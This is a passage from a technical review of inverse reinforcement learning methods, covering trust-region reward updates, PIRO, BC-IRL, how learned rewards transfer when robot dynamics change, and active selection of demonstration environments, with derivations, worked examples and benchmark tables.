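Start with a reward $r_i$ and its soft-optimal policy $\pi_i$ at temperature 1. The target for the update is the optimal-reward formula given earlier, evaluated at the current policy:

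$$t_i(s,a) = \beta \log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_{\pi_i}(s,a)}.$$

The algorithm moves the reward a fraction $e$ of the way towards this target, which gives the provisional reward

$$\tilde r = (1-e)\,r_i + e\,t_i.$$

It then improves the policy on $\tilde r$ within a *trust region*, a limit on how far the new policy may move from $\pi_i$. This is equivalent to subtracting a penalty, so the new policy maximises

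$$\mathcal H(\pi) + \mathbb E_\pi[\tilde r] - \eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i),$$

averaged over the states it visits. The multiplier $\eta$ is the price of moving away from the old policy, and a tighter limit makes it larger.

The divergence equals $-\mathcal H(\pi) - \mathbb E_\pi[\log \pi_i]$. Substituting this gives

$$(1+\eta)\,\mathcal H(\pi) + \mathbb E_\pi[\tilde r + \eta \log \pi_i].$$

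Dividing the objective by $1+\eta$ does not change which policy is best, and it gives an ordinary maximum-entropy problem with no trust region and with reward $(\tilde r + \eta\log\pi_i)/(1+\eta)$.

This reward still contains the old policy's log-probabilities. But $\pi_i$ is soft-optimal for $r_i$, so the soft-value equations give

$$\log \pi_i(a \mid s) = r_i(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[V_i(s')] - V_i(s).$$

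The last two terms are potential-based shaping with potential $V_i$. Dropping them leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so $r_i$ can take the place of $\log\pi_i$:

$$\frac{\tilde r + \eta\, r_i}{1+\eta} = \left(1-\frac{e}{1+\eta}\right) r_i + \frac{e}{1+\eta}\,t_i.$$

This is the original update with the step size $e$ replaced by $e/(1+\eta)$. The policy that was best within the trust region for the provisional reward is therefore the best overall for the corrected reward. The algorithm keeps the corrected reward and repeats. It starts with a constant reward and a uniformly random policy, which is soft-optimal for that reward, so the policy remains soft-optimal for the current reward after every update.

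For example, if $e = 0.5$ and $\eta = 4$, a state-action pair with an old reward of 1 and a target of 3 has a provisional reward of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2.0$. The corrected step size is $0.5/5 = 0.1$, so the corrected reward is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.2$.

The two-action task shows why this matters for retraining. Suppose it starts with equal rewards, a 50/50 policy and $\beta = 9$, with the same $e$ and $\eta$. The target rewards for A and B differ by 7.6, so the provisional rewards differ by 3.8 and the corrected ones by 0.76. The trust region limits the updated policy to 68/32. A new agent trained at temperature 1 on the frozen provisional reward would pick A 98% of the time. If it were trained on the corrected reward instead, it would pick A 68% of the time, matching the updated policy. With these numbers, a single update happens to reach the exact solution for $\beta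 = 9$.

Diwan and colleagues also prove that the reward update points in a direction that improves the dual objective, but this guarantees progress only if the step is small enough. In the example, a full step of 0.5 with no trust region would give a 98/2 policy, which is further from the 70/30 expert than the initial 50/50 policy.

### From the theorem to the robots

The implementation departs from this derivation in several places. On a robot, the occupancy measures in the target are unknown, so a classifier estimates their ratio. The policy gets only limited PPO training, so it may not be the best one within the trust region.

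The main version also enforces the trust region separately in every state, whereas the theorem limits only the average divergence. Each state therefore has its own multiplier, and the algorithm uses the largest one in the batch. Suppose one state has a multiplier of 1 and the largest is 4. The policy in that state has moved roughly as if the reward step were 0.25, while the reward has moved by only 0.1. The reward lags behind the policy, so the two no longer match exactly.

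In theory, each corrected reward also depends on every discriminator trained so far, and the fitted reward network represents the older ones. Errors in that network fade over later updates, at a rate that depends on the step size. After 100 updates with a corrected step of 0.1, the old reward has a weight of 0.003%. With $e = 0.5$ and $\eta = 80$, the weight would still be 54%.

A second version stays closer to the theorem by using one penalty weight, set by the experimenter, for all states. The two versions did about equally well on Ant and Walker2d, but the main version scored higher on Hopper (0.81 versus 0.56) and Humanoid (0.92 versus 0.78). Across all eight tasks, including walking and running on a simulated humanoid robot, the interquartile means were 0.79 for the main version, 0.63 for the simpler one, 0.33 for GAIL and 0.17 for AIRL. Strictly enforcing the trust region apparently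 helped more than following the theorem exactly.

The ablations indicate that the reward correction contributes a good deal. Without it, the method did poorly even with the same trust region and stored discriminators. GAIL with the same kind of trust region also did poorly, so steadier policy updates do not explain the improvement.

The method is also fairly easy to tune. On Ant, its score stayed between 0.95 and 1.02 as $e$ ranged from 0.01 to 0.99, probably because the correction shrinks steps that are too large. The method still worked when the classifier was trained until it separated the two datasets almost perfectly, which typically makes GAIL fail. Storing a single discriminator was enough to beat GAIL, although storing more made training steadier.

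The theory gives a clear reason to expect the correction to help retraining too. But all these scores come from policies trained jointly with the reward, so we don't know how much the correction, or the main version's departures from the theorem, affects a new agent trained from scratch.

The extra computation is modest. On Ant, the method took 71 seconds per million simulator steps with one stored discriminator and 82 seconds with 100, compared with 51 for GAIL and 67 for AIRL.

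### PIRO's guarantee

Chen and colleagues limit the reward's step instead of the policy's. Like the maximum-likelihood method of Zeng and colleagues, PIRO tries to make the expert's actions as probable as possible under the soft-optimal policy $\pi_\theta$. Write $\ell(\theta)$ for that log-likelihood. Evaluating it at a new reward would require the new soft-optimal policy, so PIRO uses an approximation, $\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)$, which keeps the old policy. Chen and colleagues prove that

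$$\ell(\theta_{\text{new}}) \ge \ell_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{new}}) - C \max_{s,a}\big|r_{\text{new}}(s,a) - r_{\text{old}}(s,a)\big|.$$

The two sides are equal at the old reward, so if each round chooses the new reward that maximizes the right-hand side, the likelihood never decreases from one round to the next. The proof assumes a finite number of actions, bounded rewards and an exactly soft-optimal policy in every round, so it does not cover robots with continuous torques.

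Even where the proof applies, the constant $C$ makes the guarantee nearly empty. In CartPole, with two actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, $C$ is about 111,374. Changing every reward by at most 1 can raise $\ell_{\text{old}}$ by at most $2/(1-\gamma) = 20$, the largest possible total difference between two occupancy measures. The penalty is thousands of times larger than any possible gain, so the best choice is to leave the reward unchanged, which keeps the likelihood from falling but doesn't improve it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can get stuck at the current reward and call this a known limitation of such methods.

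The practical algorithm replaces $C$ with an adjustable weight and measures the change in reward over a batch of data. On the robots, the target for that change is 0.5; the weight increases by half if the change exceeds 0.75 and decreases by a third if it falls below 0.33. On CartPole, this version reached an average return of 314, compared with 19 for the version that used the theoretical constant, although only the latter has the guarantee.

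It is also unclear how much the penalty contributes on the robots. The listed settings take one gradient step per reward update. At the start of that step the reward has not yet changed, and standard software treats the penalty's slope at that point as zero. If those settings are accurate, PIRO would be almost the same as the method of Zeng and colleagues. The joint scores are fairly close, with the older method's returns 10% lower than PIRO's on Ant and 6% lower on HalfCheetah.

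Small reward updates should still help retraining, because they make it easier for the policy to stay close to soft-optimal. Chen and colleagues report 96 to 178 seconds per iteration for PIRO, 93 to 166 for the maximum-likelihood method and 3 to 14 for GAIL.

### BC-IRL and the effect of a reward on the policy

An earlier idea was to improve the reward by asking how a change to it would alter the policy's next update. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, first run the current policy and score its experience with the reward $R_\psi$, where $\psi$ are the reward's parameters. They then take one PPO step, which produces new policy parameters $\theta'$. These depend on $\psi$, because a different reward would have pushed the policy in a different direction. Next they compare the new policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states:

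$$L(\psi) = \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim \text{expert}}\big[(\pi_{\theta'(\psi)}(s) - a)^2\big].$$

The chain rule then carries the gradient of this loss back through the PPO step to the reward:

$$\nabla_\psi L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta'}\,\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \psi}.$$

The algorithm raises the reward in a region if a higher reward there would have moved the policy's actions closer to the expert's. The loss compares actions, as in behavioural cloning, but the algorithm uses it to update only the reward, while the policy learns by reinforcement learning.

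When a policy is retrained from scratch, the reward must guide it through whatever states it visits while exploring, including states the expert never reached. In a task where a point moves to a goal from one of four corners, AIRL placed high rewards along the four demonstrated paths and low rewards elsewhere. BC-IRL's reward was shaped roughly like a smooth bowl centred on the goal, so it can guide an agent towards the goal from almost anywhere.

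Szot and colleagues trained new policies on the frozen rewards with three seeds. The scores are squared distances from the goal at the end of an episode, so lower is better:

| Method | Open space, joint → retrained | With an obstacle, joint → retrained |
|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.08 → 0.62 |
| AIRL | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.62 → 1.42 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.41 → 0.61 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 → 2.07 | 1.30 → 2.02 |

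Guided cost learning, an older maximum-entropy method, had the largest gap between joint and retrained policies. Its joint policy reached the goal almost exactly in open space, but its reward could not train a new policy. New policies trained on BC-IRL's reward did well in open space, but BC-IRL lost most of its advantage when an obstacle blocked the way. Its retrained score with the obstacle has a standard error of 0.60, so the results probably varied greatly between seeds. On a simulated arm that reaches for targets, new policies succeeded every time with BC-IRL's reward and 96% of the time with AIRL's.

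The algorithm takes only one policy step per reward update and continues from the previous policy, so it tests only whether a reward improves the current policy's next step. A reward could do this by making a local correction, yet be unable to train a policy from scratch. Taking more policy steps per reward update made little difference in open space, but Szot and colleagues did not report this comparison with the obstacle, where retraining worked less well.

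The policy update also has to be differentiable with respect to the reward. PPO meets this requirement, but SAC does not, because its policy learns from value estimates and never uses the reward directly. Results are also sensitive to the policy's learning rate. With the reward's learning rate fixed at 0.001, raising the policy's from 0.001 to 0.01 cut success on the reaching task from 100% to 28%. The tasks lasted between 5 and 50 steps, so results on them are weak evidence about hopping for 1,000 steps.

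### Choosing a method

The costs are hard to put on one scale, because the studies used different hardware and define an iteration differently:

| Method | Extra work | Reported or implied cost |
|---|---|---|
| IRL++ | Five policies and five discriminators | About 50 million steps per learner |
| EvIL | IRL++, then 19,200 shortened training runs | 3,840 to 5,120 full runs on top of IRL++ |
| Trust region IRL | Restricted policy updates and stored discriminators | 38% to 60% more time than GAIL on Ant |
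| PIRO | Limited reward updates around SAC | About 10 to 30 times GAIL's time per iteration |
| BC-IRL | A gradient through each policy update | No timings reported |

Trust region IRL is a sensible first choice when a simulator can run thousands of robots in parallel. It adds little time, works across a wide range of settings and has been tested by retraining on several tasks, though the results fall short of the expert. For a team that already has a GAIL-style method, random resets are the obvious first addition, since they take little code and had the largest effect in the IRL++ ablation. They don't combine easily with trust region IRL, because a freshly reset policy is no longer soft-optimal for the current reward and the correction would be invalid until that policy had trained again.

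If the simulator is slow, methods built on SAC are a better choice because SAC reuses old experience. Of these, f-IRL has the best published retraining scores, but another team failed to reproduce its joint scores, so it makes sense to run a small trial first. The maximum-likelihood method is a reasonable alternative that is simpler than PIRO and may perform only slightly worse. EvIL's search is worth running only if the final training will take place somewhere that requires far more resources than the simulator, or if many agents will use the same reward.

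The recordings may also rule out some methods. BC-IRL needs the expert's actions, which video does not provide. IRL++ used only states in all its experiments, and trust region IRL can learn from pairs of successive states. The SAC-based methods have the strongest record on locomotion with a single demonstration. BC-IRL is worth trying for short reaching tasks, where it trained new policies about as well from five demonstrations as from 100.

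Without a simulator, these methods would have to train on the real robot while the reward is still changing. *BiCQL-ML* avoids that by learning the reward from recorded data, although the new policy still needs somewhere to train. Sapora and colleagues suggest learning a model of the environment and evolving the potential inside it, but have not tried it. An agent could exploit errors in such a model just as it exploits errors in a reward.

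## Retraining when the dynamics change

A reward that produces good policies in the original environment may produce poor ones when the robot or its surroundings change. Demonstrations from a single environment are often not enough to separate what the expert wanted from how that environment responds to actions, so the inferred reward may mix the two.

### When the same action leads somewhere else

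Fu and colleagues give an example with three states. From state S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and both lead back to S. The true reward is +1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S, so the expert alternates between S and A.

Now shape this reward with a potential of 1 at A, −1 at B and 0 at S, without discounting. Each reward moves one step earlier:

| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
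|---|---|---|
| S, action a | 0 | +1 |
| S, action b | 0 | −1 |
| A, return to S | +1 | 0 |
| B, return to S | −1 | 0 |

Both rewards make the expert's loop optimal. Suppose the environment then changes so that a leads to B and b leads to A. A new agent trained on the shaped reward still picks a. Each loop earns it +1 under the inferred reward but −1 under the true reward.

Potential-based shaping is harmless under any dynamics if the code computes it from the state the agent actually reaches. In the changed environment, action a would then earn −1, because it leads to B. But a reward network that sees only the state and the action has no access to the next state. Its output includes the potential of the state to which the action *used* to lead. If $T(s,a)$ is that old next state, the learned reward is

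$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s).$$

When the same action leads to a state with a different potential, the added terms no longer cancel along the agent's path, and the optimal policy can change.

Retraining on AIRL's ideal state-action reward, $\log \pi_E$, gives back the expert's old action probabilities whatever the dynamics. Fu and colleagues tested how well AIRL's rewards transfer to new dynamics in random environments with 16 states and four actions. After they changed the transition probabilities, the policy that was optimal for the state-action reward did only slightly better than random choice, while the policy that was optimal for a state-only reward did as well as the one for the true reward.

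### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward $r'$ *disentangled* with respect to a set of dynamics if, under every one of them, it has the same optimal policy as the true reward $r$. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, two rewards have the same optimal policy when their soft Q-functions differ only by a function of the state:

$$Q^*_{r',T}(s,a) = Q^*_{r,T}(s,a) - f(s).$$

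In their main theorem, the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, and the learned reward gives the right policy in the training environment. If that environment is also *decomposable*, the learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

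The proof substitutes the relation between the Q-functions into the soft-value equations, which gives, for every action $a$,

$$r'(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[f(s') \mid s,a] - f(s).$$

The expectation is the only term that could depend on the action, so it must be the same for all actions. If the dynamics are deterministic, $f$ must then have the same value at every state reachable from $s$ in one step. The links between states extend this equality to all states, so $f$ is constant and $r'$ is the true reward plus a constant.

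That constant is harmless unless a fall can end the episode, in which case it can cause the survival bias described earlier.

AIRL applies the theorem by making its reward term $g$ depend only on the state and leaving the shaping to a second term, $h$. Fu and colleagues prove that if the environment is deterministic and decomposable and the true reward depends only on the state, then at the optimum $g$ equals the true reward and $h$ equals the value of each state, both up to a constant. When retraining in a new environment, the experimenter should reuse only $g$, kept frozen, because the values in $h$ describe the old environment and could slow learning. f-IRL's reward depends only on the state, so it needs no shaping network.

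### When the conditions fail

The three-state example is not decomposable. A and B are linked because the agent can choose between them from S, but S is linked to neither because the agent never has a choice between S and another state. A state-only reward of 1 in S, 0 in A and −2 in B therefore also explains the expert's behaviour, since a loop through A earns 1 and a loop through B earns −1, just as under the true reward. If a new environment lets the agent wait in place, an agent trained on this learned reward waits in S, where the true reward is 0, instead of in A, where it is 1 per step. If the expert had been able to wait during the demonstrations, S would have been linked to A and B, and the expert's behaviour would have ruled this reward out.

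The benchmark robot tasks violate a different condition, because their true reward includes a penalty for large torques, which depends on the action. A state-only reward can't express that penalty directly. In Fu and colleagues' tests in the original environment, restricting AIRL to state-only rewards lowered the joint policy's return from 1,239 to 1,089 on Ant and from 1,840 to 892 on HalfCheetah. The restriction may be worth this loss of return if the dynamics will change, but not otherwise.

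The proof also has a gap when transitions are random, because equal averages of $f$ don't imply equal values of $f$ at every possible next state. For example, if actions have no effect and every next state is drawn at random from all the states, the world is decomposable. But all policies are then equally good under any reward, so the demonstrations contain no information about the reward. MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so the gap matters little for the robots here.

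Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward disentangled with respect to all dynamics must depend only on the current state. This is too strong as worded, because adding shaping computed from the actual next state makes the reward depend on more than the current state but preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics. Their counterexample shows that a reward that depends on the action can fail when the dynamics change.

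### Matching the goal instead of the gait

In their best-known experiment, Fu and colleagues used a healthy four-legged Ant that runs sideways as the expert, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned the body to face forward and crawled with the two hind legs. This policy would score as a poor match for the expert on action agreement or state visits, although it pursues the same goal in a way its body allows. A policy copied from the healthy Ant with GAIL kept the old gait and didn't move forward at all.

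After the dynamics change, a policy trained on the inferred reward is best compared with one trained on the true reward in the new environment. The original expert's return is too high a standard if the robot has lost two legs. On the disabled ant, AIRL's new policy returned 130.3, which is 8% of the healthy expert's 1,538 but 41% of the 315.5 that TRPO reached with the true reward.

On a benchmark, the true reward determines which parts of the behaviour matter, but with human demonstrations someone has to decide which features were goals and which were only means. If a person had deliberately demonstrated the ant running sideways, perhaps to keep a camera pointed at something, the crawling policy would have left out part of the task.

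### Results on disabled legs, wind and low gravity

These are the returns on the disabled ant from Fu and colleagues and from Ni and colleagues, who repeated the test in 2020:

| What the experimenters transferred | Return | Share of the true-reward result |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 | 100% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL reward, state-only | 145.5 | 46% |
| f-IRL reward | 141.1 | 45% |
| AIRL reward, state-only | 130.3 | 41% |
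| GAN-GCL reward, state-only | −43.4 | Below zero |
| GAN-GCL reward, state-action | −44.8 | Below zero |
| GAIL policy, with no retraining | −58.8 | Below zero |

The inferred rewards clearly beat the copied policy, but even the best reached less than half of the possible return. f-IRL's reward had trained new policies to 82% of the expert's return on the unmodified Ant, so losing the legs cut its success roughly in half.

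GAN-GCL, a forerunner of AIRL that classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps, failed with both kinds of reward. Its joint policy had done poorly even on the healthy ant, so a state-only reward doesn't help if the algorithm hasn't learned the task. AIRL may also have had an advantage unrelated to disentangling, because its reward term was a linear function, close to the form of the benchmark's own reward, while GAN-GCL's discriminator was a neural network. Fu and colleagues also trained AIRL and GAN-GCL on samples from the previous 20 rounds, because they had noticed that final rewards could be hard to optimise from scratch.

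The comparison between AIRL and f-IRL is less direct than the table suggests. Ni and colleagues' figures for AIRL and the true reward are identical to Fu and colleagues', so they probably copied them. They also give the GAIL policy's return as −29.9, which is its score in Fu and colleagues' maze, not on the ant. The true-reward result therefore comes from TRPO, while Ni and colleagues trained with SAC. If SAC can score above 315.5 on the disabled ant with the true reward, f-IRL achieves less than 45% of the true-reward return.

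In the maze test, a point has to pass a wall on the left to reach the goal during the demonstrations. The wall then moves, so the point has to pass it on the right during retraining. Only policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward consistently reached the goal. The state-action rewards encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked.

Sapora and colleagues tested milder changes than the loss of two legs. In one test, the simulator replaced 5% of the policy's actions with random ones. In another, they sampled new limb sizes and joint ranges for ten variants each of Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. Hopper's segments changed in length by roughly 10% either way. In both tests, policies trained with EvIL's evolved shaping did best, policies trained on the unshaped IRL++ reward came second, and behavioural cloning came last. The cloned policies' performance fell more with new limbs than with random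 actions. Shaping evolved on the original robot therefore still helped on slightly different ones, although the results are plotted without numerical scores.

The highest scores come from Diwan and colleagues, who reused the maze and the disabled ant and added two changes to HalfCheetah, a constant headwind of 5 metres per second and the gravity of Mars:

| Method | Flipped maze | Disabled Ant | HalfCheetah in wind | HalfCheetah in Mars gravity |
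|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust region IRL | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| AIRL | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| NEAR | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.10 | −0.06 |

Oddly, trust region IRL scores higher on the disabled ant (0.89) than when retraining on the healthy one (0.63), and so does AIRL (0.42 against 0.10). The two sets of scores are probably on different scales, since a disabled ant could hardly reach 89% of a healthy expert's return. If a score of 1 for the disabled ant means the best result on that ant, AIRL's 0.42 is close to the 41% from 2017. The disabled ant's scores may also be higher because a slow crawl is easier to learn than a fast run.

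HalfCheetah in low gravity was the hardest case for all three methods. One plausible reason is that the robot spends more time in the air, in postures missing from the demonstrations, where the reward network has to extrapolate. The state-only theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the reward produces the right policy throughout the training environment and doesn't cover a network fitted to a limited set of states. Diwan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't remove the shaping ambiguity. They show good transfer in experiments but don't prove that it will occur.

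### The dispute over AIRL's transfer claims

Several later studies found that AIRL transferred poorly, even with the more efficient SAC in place of TRPO. In March 2024, Zhang, Liu and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that SAC was itself the problem. They tested three transfers between mazes, one to the disabled ant, and one to an ant with legs twice as long.

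SAC made AIRL's joint policies better but its rewards less transferable. When PPO trained the joint policy and SAC trained the new one, the new policies performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward in all five tests. When SAC trained the joint policy, transfer was poor whichever algorithm did the retraining. PPO followed by SAC also worked with rewards saved at six different points late in training, so the result is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of checkpoint.

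Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They derive an extra term in the reward learned with SAC, the average log-probability of the next action, which would tie the reward to the old policy. But the derivation assumes an entropy bonus for the learner and not for the expert. If both use the same temperature, the extra term cancels. AIRL's training reward already includes $-\log\pi$, so PPO maximises entropy in AIRL too.

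In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (October 2024) used the same five tests but attributed the poor transfer to noisier updates when an algorithm learns from old data. Their calculation relies on importance weights, which correct for the difference between the old policy and the current one, but standard SAC doesn't use them. PPO may still be the better choice for learning the reward, but neither paper has established why.

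Both papers also replace decomposability with a condition on the matrix $P$ of transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy. With $|\mathcal S|$ states and identity matrix $I$, the condition is

$$\operatorname{rank}(P - I) = |\mathcal S| - 1.$$

The proof treats the difference between the learned and true rewards as an unknown, but then solves the equations as if it were zero. This comes close to assuming the result. The world in which actions have no effect is again a counterexample, because it meets the rank condition even though its demonstrations contain no information about the reward.

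The October paper adds a proof that large random transition matrices almost always meet the condition. But in its basic model, any state can lead to any other in one step, whereas a Hopper can only move to a nearby posture. The proof therefore only weakly supports the claim that AIRL's framework is sound and the only problem is the choice of learning algorithm.

As printed, the October algorithm transfers AIRL's full training reward, $f - \log\pi$, instead of $g$. This may be a notation error, but it needs checking.

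Diwan and colleagues also used PPO for both stages, but their AIRL scored only 0.06 on the flipped maze, with a spread of 0.64 between seeds. In the 2024 papers, PPO for both stages was among the best combinations on the corresponding maze. An independent test that trains SAC and PPO on the same frozen AIRL rewards and reports numerical scores would help resolve this discrepancy.

### Choosing where to observe the expert

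Restricting the reward to states is one way to remove the ambiguity, and observing the expert in more than one environment is another. In the three-state example, the expert would choose b after the actions swap, but the shaped reward predicts a, so one more demonstration would be strong evidence against the shaped reward. Earlier theoretical work showed that, for experts with an entropy bonus, two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can determine the reward up to a constant.

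Demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect, so it matters which environments the expert works in. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (November 2026) proposed a way to choose them. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the expert is soft-optimal at a known temperature.

For each environment $P$, they calculate an information matrix $I_P$, the second derivative of the optimal soft value with respect to the reward weights. It measures how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to a change in each weight. Changes that have no effect on behaviour, such as shaping, get zero information. If $I_k$ is the total from the first $k$ rounds of demonstrations, the gain from visiting $P$ next is

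$$g_k(P) = \big\lVert I_k^{\dagger/2}\, I_P\, I_k^{\dagger/2} \big\rVert_2,$$

where $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. This is the largest ratio of new information to existing information in any direction. Suppose earlier demonstrations supplied 100 units of information about one weight and 1 unit about another. An environment that adds 10 units about the well-known weight has a gain of 0.1, while one that adds 2 units about the other has a gain of 2, so the algorithm picks the latter.

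The gain depends on the unknown true weights, so the algorithm first cycles through all the environments until its estimate is good enough. Villin and colleagues prove that, after this phase, the worst shortfall in true return across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. That rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are. In an environment outside the set, some error can remain however many demonstrations are given, if behaviour there depends on parts of the reward that none of the training environments reveal.

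They tested this on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, or from just one of them, and then faced 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the worst shortfall multiplied by 100, so lower is better:

| Method | Training environments all about equally different | Some similar, some very different |
|---|---|---|
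| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after cycling | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, the inferred reward transferred worse than a cloned policy. The reward could depend on both state and action, so it could encode the training environment's dynamics. This result is direct evidence against assuming that rewards inherently transfer better than policies.

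Active choice helps most when some environments reveal more than others, and has no advantage over cycling when they all reveal the same information. In a set of 100 small mazes, active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In those mazes the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable squares were equally rewarding.

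The version without the initial cycling did best in practice, although the guarantee doesn't apply to it. The method must also compute an optimal policy for every environment it uses, which is easy in a maze with 49 states but takes a lot of computation for a robot. Villin and colleagues suggest extending it to neural networks by using the last hidden layer as the features. For Ant, a simpler first experiment would be to record experts with several leg lengths, learn a single reward from all of them, and retrain on the disabled body.
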